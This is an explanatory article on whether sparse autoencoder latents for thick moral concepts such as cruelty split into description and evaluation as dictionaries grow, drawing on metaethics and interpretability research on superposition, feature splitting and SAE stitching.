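# Sparse autoencoder feature splitting and thick moral concepts: do features for cruelty or generosity divide into description and evaluation?

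## What is a thick moral concept, and what does a sparse autoencoder do?

A thick moral concept, such as cruelty or generosity, both describes and evaluates. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether the description and the evaluation can be separated. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal states of a language model into a long list of simpler parts, many of which people can name. If one of those parts represents cruelty, a researcher can ask a similar question about it, which is whether an SAE with a longer list would split it into a description of what the cruel person does and a separate negative evaluation. No published study appears to have tested this with thick concepts, so the answer has to rest on theory and on experiments with other concepts.

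### Thick and thin concepts

Calling an act wrong condemns it but conveys almost nothing else about it, since the act might be a theft, a lie or a broken promise. Calling an act cruel also condemns it, but adds that somebody suffered and that the agent wanted that or did not care. Cruel and generous are thick concepts, which both evaluate and describe, while wrong and good are thin concepts, which evaluate with little or no description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives selfish as another example. To call an act selfish is to call it bad in some way, but not every bad act is selfish, because the agent must also have put herself ahead of others to some degree.

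The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the labels in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), with examples including treachery, brutality and courage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he took the word "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who had taken it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle and Geertz used it for descriptions rich in intention and cultural meaning, which did not have to evaluate anything. R. M. Hare had made a similar distinction in 1952, between "primarily" and "secondarily" evaluative words.

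Williams characterised thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world", meaning that they often give a person a reason to act and that whether they apply depends on how things are. This characterisation is not entirely neutral, because a moral realist, who believes that there are facts about what is good, will reply that the world guides the use of "good" as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is remarkably hard to say what thick concepts are in terms that every side could accept, beyond the idea that they somehow combine evaluation with description.

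The separability question is how thick concepts combine description and evaluation. Separabilists hold that an analysis can divide cruel into a descriptive part and an evaluative part, such as "willingly causes suffering, and is bad for it". Inseparabilists hold that cruel is a single concept that can't be divided this way, and that to describe something as cruel is already to evaluate it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two positions reductive and non-reductive. The dispute matters beyond particular words because many debates about the nature of ethics assume a sharp line between the evaluative and the non-evaluative, and an indivisible concept would fall on both sides of it.

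### Activations, directions and superposition

The philosophical question is about concepts, while an SAE works on the numbers inside one trained model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. This list is the activation vector, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

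Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what such numbers represent, mostly start from the linear representation hypothesis: each feature, meaning each property that the model represents, has its own direction in this space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

where h(x) is the activation vector for an input x, each w is the direction of one feature, each ρ(x) is the degree to which the input has the corresponding property, and d is the number of features. Applied to cruelty, the formula leaves two possibilities open. The model may have a direction for causing suffering and another for badness, and add them together when it meets a cruel act. Or cruelty may have a direction of its own, which the model does not assemble from anything else.

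There is decent evidence for linear directions in general. Another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), cites work that found linear representations of place and time, and a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. But *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same. Days of the week and months of the year are also awkward cases, because they seem to lie on circles, which take two dimensions each. Shi and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how to interpret those circles.

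A space of n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to one another, and a model plausibly represents far more properties than that. Superposition is the proposal that it does so by letting the directions overlap. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a single number h has to carry two features, f₁ and f₂, each either on (1) or off (0). If h = f₁ − f₂, a positive value means the first feature is on, and a negative value means the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is zero, as it is when both are off. If each feature is on for one token in a hundred, independently of the other, the scheme fails on one token in ten thousand.

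Overlap therefore does little harm when features are rare and seldom occur together. Features for describing and condemning cruelty don't fit that pattern if both are active whenever somebody is cruel. If a model stored them in opposite directions, they would cancel each other out in passages about cruelty.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that show this behaviour. Whether a feature ended up in superposition changed abruptly with the conditions, like a phase change in physics. They thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features can in theory be exponential in the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one.

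### Why not read the neurons?

A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's hidden layers, so its activity is one entry in an activation vector. Neurons would be the obvious units to study if each stood for one thing, but in 2023 that looked very unlikely. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Superposition was the leading explanation, since overlapping directions cannot all line up with separate neurons. Shi and colleagues point out another possible explanation. If two features at right angles each line up with a neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

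Recent studies dispute the pessimism about neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main role, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the figure depends on the thresholds chosen. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant role, while some are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they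 sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do.

Not everyone agrees that this makes models easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest.

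These results weaken the original case for SAEs, but they leave the question about thick concepts open. A neuron's one main function could be to represent cruelty, with description and condemnation together. Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, so they can see what happens to a cruelty feature as that number grows.

### The sparse autoencoder step by step

An SAE takes in an activation vector and approximates it by combining a few items from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors of 512 numbers each. The language model stays fixed during training.

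The encoder comes first. It multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E, adds a vector of constants a, and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

f = ReLU(Ex + a)

Each entry of f belongs to one latent, which is one unit of the dictionary. An entry is never negative, and a latent is active on a token if its entry is above zero. A direction in activation space can represent both poles of a scale, such as bad and good, but a latent can only add its direction in varying amounts, not subtract it. So one would expect an SAE to need separate latents for positive and negative valence, meaning whether an evaluation is favorable or unfavorable.

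The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Every latent has a decoder direction, a vector of the same length as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, adds up the results, and adds another vector of constants b:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

Here m is the number of latents, also called the dictionary size or width. Training adjusts E, a, b and the directions d so as to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

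loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and low activity. Without the penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of latents at once in combinations a reader couldn't interpret.

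This loss has a loophole, because halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues closed it by fixing each decoder direction at length one, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Even with this fix, the penalty pushes the values of active latents below what the best reconstruction would need. Later designs control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets the latent to zero when its value falls below that threshold, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

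Width is different from L0, the average number of latents active per token. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with widths from 768 to 98,304. L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The widest dictionary had 128 times as many latents as the narrowest, but fewer than one in two thousand of them were active on a typical token. Representing cruelty with separate latents for description and valence would use two of the roughly forty active latents instead of one.

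The loss does not refer to meaning, so researchers name a latent after training, by reading the passages on which it is most active and checking which output words its direction makes more likely. One latent that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which its activity was high. When they switched the latent off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. The label is therefore supported both by what the encoder detects and by how the decoder direction affects the output. The match is still imperfect, because the latent was inactive on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent was active instead.

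Arabic script is also an easy case, because a list of characters is enough to determine what belongs to it. Philosophers dispute whether any list of plain descriptions could determine what counts as cruel. A researcher who labels a latent "cruelty" has to rely on people or another model to judge which passages are cruel.

### Two ways for a cruelty latent to divide

A small dictionary might have a single latent for all kinds of cruelty, while a larger dictionary trained on the same activations has several latents in its place. Researchers call this feature splitting, but the term covers two quite different outcomes.

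In a subtype split, the new latents stand for narrower cases, such as cruelty to animals, cruel jokes and cruel punishments. A passage about a boy pulling the wings off a fly activates the animal latent and leaves the others at or near zero. Each new latent is as thick as the old one, since calling an act cruelty to animals still both describes and condemns it.

In component separation, the same passage activates two new latents, one for deliberately causing suffering and one for negative valence. Each should also be active without the other. The valence latent should be active on fraud and broken promises, and the descriptive latent on a passage whose narrator reports the suffering coldly or even with approval.

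The philosophical question is only about a separation between description and evaluation, so it is not enough for several latents to be active together. If the passage about the fly activated one latent for insects and another for cruelty, the dictionary would have separated components, but a single latent would still represent both the description of cruelty and its condemnation.

Most reports of feature splitting describe splits into subtypes. In the standard example, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 latents. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to strings that encode ordinary text. Even many such splits would give no reason to expect a latent for cruelty to split into description and evaluation.

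The closest result to component separation in this literature comes from Leask and colleagues, who trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a large one. The smaller SAE decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into components that included science, Germany and fame. Those components resembled latents in smaller dictionaries, so in this case the larger dictionary held the compound. They use coloured shapes to illustrate how this could happen. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. If cruelty were represented in the same way, the small dictionary would have separate latents for description and valence, and the large one would have a single latent that combined them.

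## Do philosophers think cruelty can be divided into a description and an evaluation?

Philosophers disagree about whether cruelty can be divided into a description and an evaluation, and those who think it can disagree about what the parts are. Both disagreements matter for a study of language models, because different analyses suggest different structures inside a system that uses the word "cruel" competently. They only suggest these structures, however, because the philosophers wanted to explain what a word means or when it applies, and a system might apply it correctly in some other way.

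### The two-part analysis

C. L. Stevenson and R. M. Hare gave the simplest version of separabilism in the 1940s and 1950s. Both were non-cognitivists, who hold that a moral judgment mainly expresses an attitude or a prescription, not a belief that could be true or false. Words like "cruel" are awkward for this view because they seem to state facts, so Stevenson and Hare divided the meaning of such words into a factual part and an attitude. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) paraphrases their view as follows: to apply such a word to something is to say that it has certain purely descriptive qualities, and to approve or disapprove of it because of them. Calling an act cruel might then mean "this act causes deep suffering, and I disapprove of it for that".

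The words "for that" are needed because an act can cause suffering and be bad for some other reason. Suppose a dentist causes pain during a necessary treatment and then overcharges the patient. The dentist has caused suffering and done something bad, but has not been cruel. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, makes the same point about "tactful". On a two-part analysis, an act must count as tactful if and only if it has some descriptive property T and is good in virtue of being T. So even on the simplest separabilist view, a system that only registered "suffering" and "bad" side by side would sometimes misapply "cruel".

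In Hare's version, the description alone determines which acts the word covers. It works as a rule for applying the word because, Hare held, anyone who judges an act good for having certain descriptive features must, to be consistent, make the same judgment about any other act with those features. In principle there could be a neutral word that covered exactly the same acts as "cruel", just as "German" covers the same people as the insult "Kraut". The attitude could also change while the description stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hare's example of an act that was fun because it was cruel, where "cruel" might convey something positive.

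If a language model worked like this, one component would be active on all cruel acts and no others, regardless of how anyone felt about them, and another would represent the disapproval. That would be the clearest case of component separation. But Hare's analysis leaves open whether a model would store the two separately, since the description and the disapproval appear together in most text.

### McDowell's outsider

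In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), the philosopher John McDowell questioned whether such neutral descriptions always exist. He imagined a community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who observes the community without trying to understand what its members admire. Philosophers call the result the disentangling argument, although its conclusion is that disentangling fails. Applied to cruelty, it runs as follows:

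1. If "cruel" divides into a description and an evaluation in Hare's way, the description alone fixes the word's extension, meaning the set of things it applies to.
2. An outsider could then learn to apply the word correctly to new cases without any grasp of why the community condemns cruelty.
3. No outsider could do this.
4. So no purely descriptive concept has the same extension as "cruel", and the word does not divide in Hare's way.

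The outsider in McDowell's argument does not even try to make sense of the community's attitudes. McDowell denies that such a person could predict how the community will use a word, though he accepts that someone could do so without sharing its attitudes. Bernard Williams, who took up the argument, wrote that an observer has to grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination. Blomberg objects that nobody has explained how this can be more than learning a descriptive equivalent and still differ from sharing the values.

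The argument depends mostly on the claim that no outsider could succeed, which McDowell supports with a thought experiment, not a proof. The difficulty of finding the description is some evidence for the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Margaret Little's observation that people struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their understanding of cruelty. Hilary Putnam gave two counterexamples to describing cruelty as "causes deep suffering". Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused great pain without being cruel. And someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any pain.

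Still, a description may exist even if no one can state it. People used the word "water" correctly long before anyone knew that water is H2O. An outsider might likewise identify a descriptive property that ordinary speakers could not put into words.

A language model learns the word "cruel" from text full of people condemning, excusing and complaining, so it learns the insiders' reactions along with the word. It is therefore not McDowell's outsider, and its competence with "cruel" is no evidence against him. If McDowell is right, the model should use evaluative information to work out what is cruel, and no purely descriptive latent should be active on exactly the cruel cases. This leaves open whether the evaluative information would have its own component.

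### Replies from Hare and Blackburn

McDowell's wider target was non-cognitivism. Blomberg reconstructs the case against it from four premises:

- Some moral concepts have genuine standards of correct use.
- If non-cognitivism is true, any concept with such standards must pick out a natural kind, meaning a kind that belongs in a scientific picture of the world.
- If a concept picks out a natural kind, the outsider could in principle master its extension.
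- The outsider could not master the extension of at least one moral concept that has genuine standards.

If all four are true, non-cognitivism is false. Stevenson could avoid this conclusion by denying that moral concepts have genuine standards, since he thought that people resolve conflicts of interest by persuasion, not reasoning. Blomberg considers this a serious drawback, because philosophers now widely expect a theory of ethics to explain how moral judgments can be correct or incorrect.

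Hare thought that an outsider, someone who does not share the values behind a moral concept, can always learn how others apply it. He imagined a hard-bitten person who does not value kindness but can recognise the qualities that other people call kind. Shown a new person with very similar qualities, this observer could predict that others will call that person kind too. Blomberg replies that Hare needs to show, rather than assume, that these qualities are descriptive and that something descriptive unites them. Blomberg sees a clash of intuitions between Hare and McDowell, but puts the heavier burden on Hare because he has to defend his claim for every thick concept, while McDowell needs only one exception.

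Simon Blackburn, a more recent non-cognitivist, denies that genuine standards require a natural kind. He sees no reason to expect, in advance, that all the things people react to in the same way will share a descriptive feature. He thinks consistency in ethics means that people should worry when they react differently to two cases without being able to point to a difference. Blackburn accepts that "funny" and "gross" have no unifying descriptive feature, but he thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" do. One reason to expect this is that a word with a descriptive pattern is easier to teach. If he is right, a model might have a descriptive latent that closely matches cruelty and nothing similar for grossness, and a result about cruelty would not generalise to every thick term.

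Blackburn also shows how an attitude could affect a word's extension without being part of its meaning. People who say "fat" with a sneer might exempt the tenor Luciano Pavarotti because they admire him too much to sneer at him. The description would then apply to more people than the sneering word, and the speakers' attitude would decide which fat people the word covers. Roberts points out that this escapes McDowell's argument only if the exemptions follow no rule. If they followed one, adding it to the description would again give a neutral word with the same extension.

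Blomberg concludes that the disentangling argument is surprisingly weak for one that philosophers invoke so often. It depends on a contestable intuition about the outsider and on commitments that several non-cognitivists do not have. But the argument's failure to refute non-cognitivism does not show that Hare's analysis of "cruel" is correct. Blackburn's replies work because they do not require a description that matches the word exactly.

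### Evaluation inside the description

Separabilists can go further and accept McDowell's claim about the outsider. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, concede that his argument defeats Stevenson's and Hare's analyses, in which the description alone determines what the concept applies to. They offer two other patterns of analysis in which the description alone does not determine this. Neither pattern requires non-cognitivism, and Elstein and Hurka point out that Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, who both believed in moral truths, were separabilists too.

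In one pattern, the description specifies a general type of property, and the evaluation selects particular properties within that type. Their example is "selfish", as applied to acts regardless of motive. In outline:

*An act is selfish if and only if it is wrong, and it has certain properties, all to do with serving the agent's happiness instead of other people's, that make every act with those properties wrong.*

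The analysis does not list the properties. Suppose someone chooses 10 units of happiness for herself over 11 units for other people. A strict impartialist will call that selfish. Someone who thinks people may give their own happiness some extra weight will disagree, but will still call it selfish to prefer 10 units for oneself to 1,000 for others. Both use the same concept with the same descriptive part, but they disagree about which ways of favouring oneself are wrong. An outsider who knew only the descriptive part could not tell how much favouring of oneself a community counts as selfish.

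Jonathan Dancy, who thinks description and evaluation can't be separated in such concepts, objected to an earlier analysis of this kind by Allan Gibbard. Dancy argued that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term, so the descriptive part must be able to stand alone. Elstein and Hurka agree, but reply that the descriptive part alone applies to different things than the whole concept does. For example, the descriptive part of "distributively just" applies to every distribution, including the unjust ones.

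The other pattern is for virtues and vices, and it places a second thin evaluation inside the description. Elstein and Hurka use it to answer Putnam. They first add a motive, so that cruelty requires either a desire for the pain or indifference to it. This excludes the surgeons, and also falling rocks. They then replace "pain" with "evil", in the sense of anything bad that befalls someone. Written out in the form that they use for courage, the analysis becomes:

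*An act is cruel if and only if it is bad, and it causes some evil, either from a desire for that evil or with indifference to it, and this makes any such act bad.*

Here "bad" evaluates the act, while "evil" evaluates its result. The debaucher is cruel because wasting a great talent is an evil, or at least deprives the victim of a great good. To know which acts are cruel, we have to know which outcomes are bad for people, which is an evaluative question. That question also arises when nobody has been cruel, since losing the talent would be just as bad if an illness had caused it.

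This analysis is separabilist because it uses only descriptions and thin evaluations. But it contains two evaluations of different things, a motive that connects them, and the claim that the act is bad because of that connection, so it treats cruelty as more than the sum of a description and a valence.

Compassion shows why the arrangement of evaluations within a concept matters. Elstein and Hurka suggest that one might analyse compassion as sorrow at another person's misfortune, which makes it a good response to something bad. Sorrow at another person's good fortune is a bad response to something good. Both combine sorrow with one positive and one negative evaluation. An SAE's decoder adds directions together, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. If a model had only one direction for "good" and one for "bad", the two kinds of sorrow could have the same representation. To tell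 them apart, the model would need separate directions for good responses and good outcomes, or a direction for the whole combination.

If Elstein and Hurka are right, we would expect a competent system to represent at least the harm to the victim, the agent's motive and the badness of the act. A latent for suffering and another for negative valence would capture only some of this.

One might also expect many virtue terms to share one representation of goodness. Elstein and Hurka reject the view that the goodness relevant to courage differs from the goodness relevant to integrity, because they say it would turn obvious connections into coincidences. For example, if preserving Greece was good enough to make the Spartans' stand at Thermopylae courageous, it was also good enough for their refusal of a bribe to show integrity.

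But separabilism does not require all thick terms to share a single valence. Gibbard, for example, analyzes "lewd" using a special feeling of shock and censure that goes with finding something lewd, not general disapproval. A search for one valence direction behind every thick term could therefore fail even if each term divided into description and evaluation.

### Why inseparabilists need shapelessness

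If separabilists can accept that the outsider would fail, inseparabilists need a further claim to distinguish their view. Roberts argues that this claim is shapelessness, the idea that the things a thick term applies to share nothing that can be stated in purely descriptive terms. On this view, all cruel acts do have something in common, namely that they are cruel.

Each cruel act still has descriptive features that make it cruel. Most philosophers accept that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, meaning that two things cannot differ in value without also differing in some other way. McDowell argues that supervenience does not require the same features to recur from case to case. Roberts uses tact as one example. It can be tactful to leave a conversation unnoticed, to stay and draw attention to oneself, or even to interrupt someone rudely if that saves them from a blunder.

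Roberts reaches shapelessness by comparing inseparabilism with analyses like Elstein and Hurka's. Elstein and Hurka think some descriptive property unites all selfish acts, although the meaning of "selfish" does not specify it. On their view, an outsider would be very unlikely to find this property, but it would be possible. Inseparabilists have to say that it is impossible, because there is no such property.

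Even shapelessness does not establish inseparability, since a separabilist could accept it. She could say that a tactful act is good because of features to do with other people's feelings, and that those features follow no descriptive pattern. Roberts concludes that inseparabilists must also deny that the evaluation in a thick concept is thin. Calling an act tactful is then an evaluation in its own right and not a way of calling it good. Kirchin defends a view of this kind in *Thick Evaluation* (2017). He holds that thick concepts are as purely evaluative as thin ones but more specific. He also argues that a thick concept can convey a positive stance in one case and a negative one in another.

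Nobody has proved shapelessness. According to Roberts, McDowell showed that it is compatible with supervenience but did not argue that it is true, and there is no conclusive argument against it either. On her account, shapelessness has a drawback, because inseparabilists have to give up useful general principles about which non-evaluative features make an act tactful or cruel, and judge case by case.

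An inseparabilist would expect a competent system to represent cruelty as something more than a description and a valence. But if the valence of a thick concept can vary, a separate valence latent is consistent with this view. The view would be harder to defend if the rest of the representation were purely descriptive and still applied to exactly the cases that "cruel" does. Inseparabilists would also be strict about what counts as purely descriptive. Roberts takes them to regard "suffering" as evaluative, so a latent labelled "causes suffering" would not obviously be the descriptive part of cruelty.

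Blomberg reports Dancy's argument that it is at least possible for a network to learn a concept whose instances share no descriptive pattern. Dancy appealed to connectionist models, which are neural networks, and to prototype theories, on which people classify things by their resemblance to typical examples. A network might group cruel acts through many overlapping resemblances without relying on any one feature they all share. This does not settle whether an SAE would find a single latent for the group or only many narrow ones.

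### Evaluation outside the meaning

Pekka Väyrynen questions whether the evaluation belongs to the meaning of a thick term, as inseparabilists and many separabilists assume. His evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, includes people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste". They avoid saying that Isolde is chaste, but also avoid saying that she isn't or asking whether she is. If the praise were part of the literal content, it should disappear from the denial and the question, because neither asserts that she is chaste. It seems to persist, which suggests that speakers convey it in some other way. Defenders of the usual view can reply that speakers convey two evaluations, one through the word's meaning and another by being willing to use the word. In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Väyrynen argues that the description would leave partly open which cases a term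 applies to, whether or not the evaluation belongs to its meaning. Context could help to settle the rest, such as whether "generous" concerns money or time. In *Shapelessness in context* (2014), he argues that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain shapelessness too. If he is right, a competent system would represent a description that varies with context, together with what people usually convey by choosing the word. A model could still store the two as one feature, because its activations reflect how people use words as well as what the words literally mean.

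## What happens to a dictionary's features as it gets larger?

Whichever analysis of cruelty is right, researchers who use an SAE study the model's representation of cruelty only through a dictionary whose size they chose. As the dictionary grows, it usually gains latents for narrower cases, rarer concepts, and combinations of things that a smaller dictionary represented separately. None of these changes is component separation. But there is recent evidence that general latents can disappear at medium sizes and return at large ones, and the same might happen to a latent for negative valence.

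### Early observations, 2023 and 2024

The base64 latent that had split into three split further when Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 4,096 latents to 16,384, where they found many more base64 latents. The three in the 4,096-latent dictionary together covered roughly the same text as the original one. The division between letters and digits probably comes from the model's tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token. A digit token in a base64 string is therefore never followed by another digit, so the model can make a slightly different prediction there. The third latent had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found readable text.

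In another example, a latent in the smallest dictionary was active on "the" in mathematical prose and made general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. The largest of the three dictionaries had separate latents for "the" in machine learning and in abstract algebra. The first made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and the second made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely.

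In these examples, the narrower latents differ in the next words the model predicts. Cruelty to animals and cruel jokes also lead to different words, so a cruelty latent would probably split along those lines. But the "the" latents both split and merged from one dictionary size to the next, so they did not form a neat tree. This was an early sign that larger dictionaries also combine features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The nominal sizes are somewhat misleading because about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

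The researchers mapped the neighbours of several latents, measuring closeness by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the smallest.

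The map closest to moral psychology covers the area around a latent for inner conflict. One part of it contains latents about balancing trade-offs, near others about opposing principles and legal conflict. Latents about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are relatively far from these. The two groups represent different kinds of conflict, such as a legal conflict and a guilty conscience, rather than a description and an evaluation of the same conflict, although their difference in emotional charge could look like a separation by valence. The map also shows only which directions are similar, not which latents are active on the same passage, so it can't distinguish a subtype split from component separation.

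Dictionary size also affects which rare concepts have a latent. Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not, and larger dictionaries covered rarer elements. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern for cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have that chance. If the rule holds for moral terms, a latent for cruelty should appear in a much smaller dictionary than one for a rare thick term such as "lewd".

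A concept without a latent may still be present in the reconstructed activations. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together specify New York City. Similarly, a dictionary with no latent for cruelty might represent it with several others, perhaps including one for suffering and one for badness.

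### How much of a larger dictionary is new?

The early studies gave examples of splitting and of new concepts, but did not measure how common each was. Leask and colleagues developed a way to measure this in 2025. They wanted to know whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of units that is unique (it has no variations), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (its units do not divide into smaller ones).

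Leask and colleagues tested completeness with SAE stitching, a procedure that adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its active latents. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which is now counted twice, and they call the added latent a reconstruction latent.

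Testing every combination of latents would take too much computing, so they instead found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller dictionary for each latent in the larger one. For their eight GPT-2 dictionaries, they classed a latent as novel if this similarity was below 0.7, meaning an angle of more than about 45 degrees.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post about the same experiments, Bussmann and Leask called this threshold somewhat arbitrary. They compared the dictionary of 1,536 latents with the one of 768. The threshold classed 657 of the larger dictionary's latents as novel, and adding them one at a time improved the reconstruction in 628 cases. Adding all 657 together reduced the error by almost 10%. The other 879 were classed as reconstruction latents, and adding these one at a time made the reconstruction worse in 598 cases. So the threshold is quite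 reliable for novel latents and less so for reconstruction latents.

One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller dictionary concerned suggesting or noting something, certainty, and protection, with similarities of only 0.30 to 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the error rose by 0.59 in the smaller dictionary and by 0.29 in the larger one. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing something, and had not just represented the phrase more coarsely.

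Leask and colleagues repeated the comparison on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The best threshold was 0.4, or about 66 degrees, so the angle that best separates new information from old varies between models. The proportion of novel latents also depends on how much the dictionaries differ in size. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports that 73.8% of latents were novel when stitched from a standard dictionary of 65,536 into one of 4,096.

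Reconstruction latents cannot simply be added to the smaller dictionary, but they can replace the latents they resemble. Leask and colleagues linked each latent in the larger dictionary to every latent in the smaller one whose similarity to it exceeded the threshold, then swapped whole linked groups. When they moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, swaps improved the reconstruction on average, although most of the individual swaps they analyzed made it worse. Nearly all swaps reduced the number of active latents, so the replacements mainly represent the same information with fewer of them.

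In the discussion below the post by Bussmann and Leask, a reader asked whether the latents produced by a split are alternatives (a subtype split) or are active together (component separation). Someone replied that one weekday latent in the smallest dictionary became separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary of 49,152 latents, with some latents for several days in between. This is a subtype split, since a token that names Monday does not also name Tuesday.

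The threshold could misclassify latents for thick concepts. Suppose a larger dictionary has a cruelty latent whose direction is an equal mix of two perpendicular directions from the smaller one, for suffering and badness. Its similarity to each is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent. If the mix has three such directions, perhaps for harm, motive and badness, the similarity to each falls to 1/√3, or about 0.58. The rule would then class the cruelty latent as novel, even though the smaller dictionary already had all its parts. Such errors were probably uncommon in the GPT-2 comparison, because nearly all the novel latents improved the reconstruction, but a researcher would have to check a cruelty latent for them.

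### Latents that combine several things

Some reconstruction latents closely resembled more than one latent in the smaller dictionary. Composition explains this, while splitting alone does not. For example, one latent for a blue square can replace separate latents for blue and for square. Combinations need many more latents than their parts, since ten colours and ten shapes take 20 latents separately but 100 in combination. A larger dictionary has more room for combinations, and using them lowers the sparsity penalty.

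To find out how common such compounds are, Leask and colleagues used their meta-SAE, the second SAE that broke down the Einstein latent. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary and gave it 2,304 units, called meta-latents. Because there were about 21 times as many directions as meta-latents, the meta-SAE could not give each direction its own unit and had to learn parts that many directions share. It used an average of four meta-latents per direction and explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

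The meta-latents for Einstein included science, Germany, fame, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words that start with R, and activities and actions in general. A latent for the Android operating system had meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

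The researchers also tested whether the breakdowns made sense for a random sample of 1,000 latents. For each latent, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of its active meta-latents and asked which of five descriptions of latents fitted best. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the meta-latents are relevant, but not that they are complete. The four wrong answers described random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly, and the meta-SAE left almost 45% of the variance unexplained.

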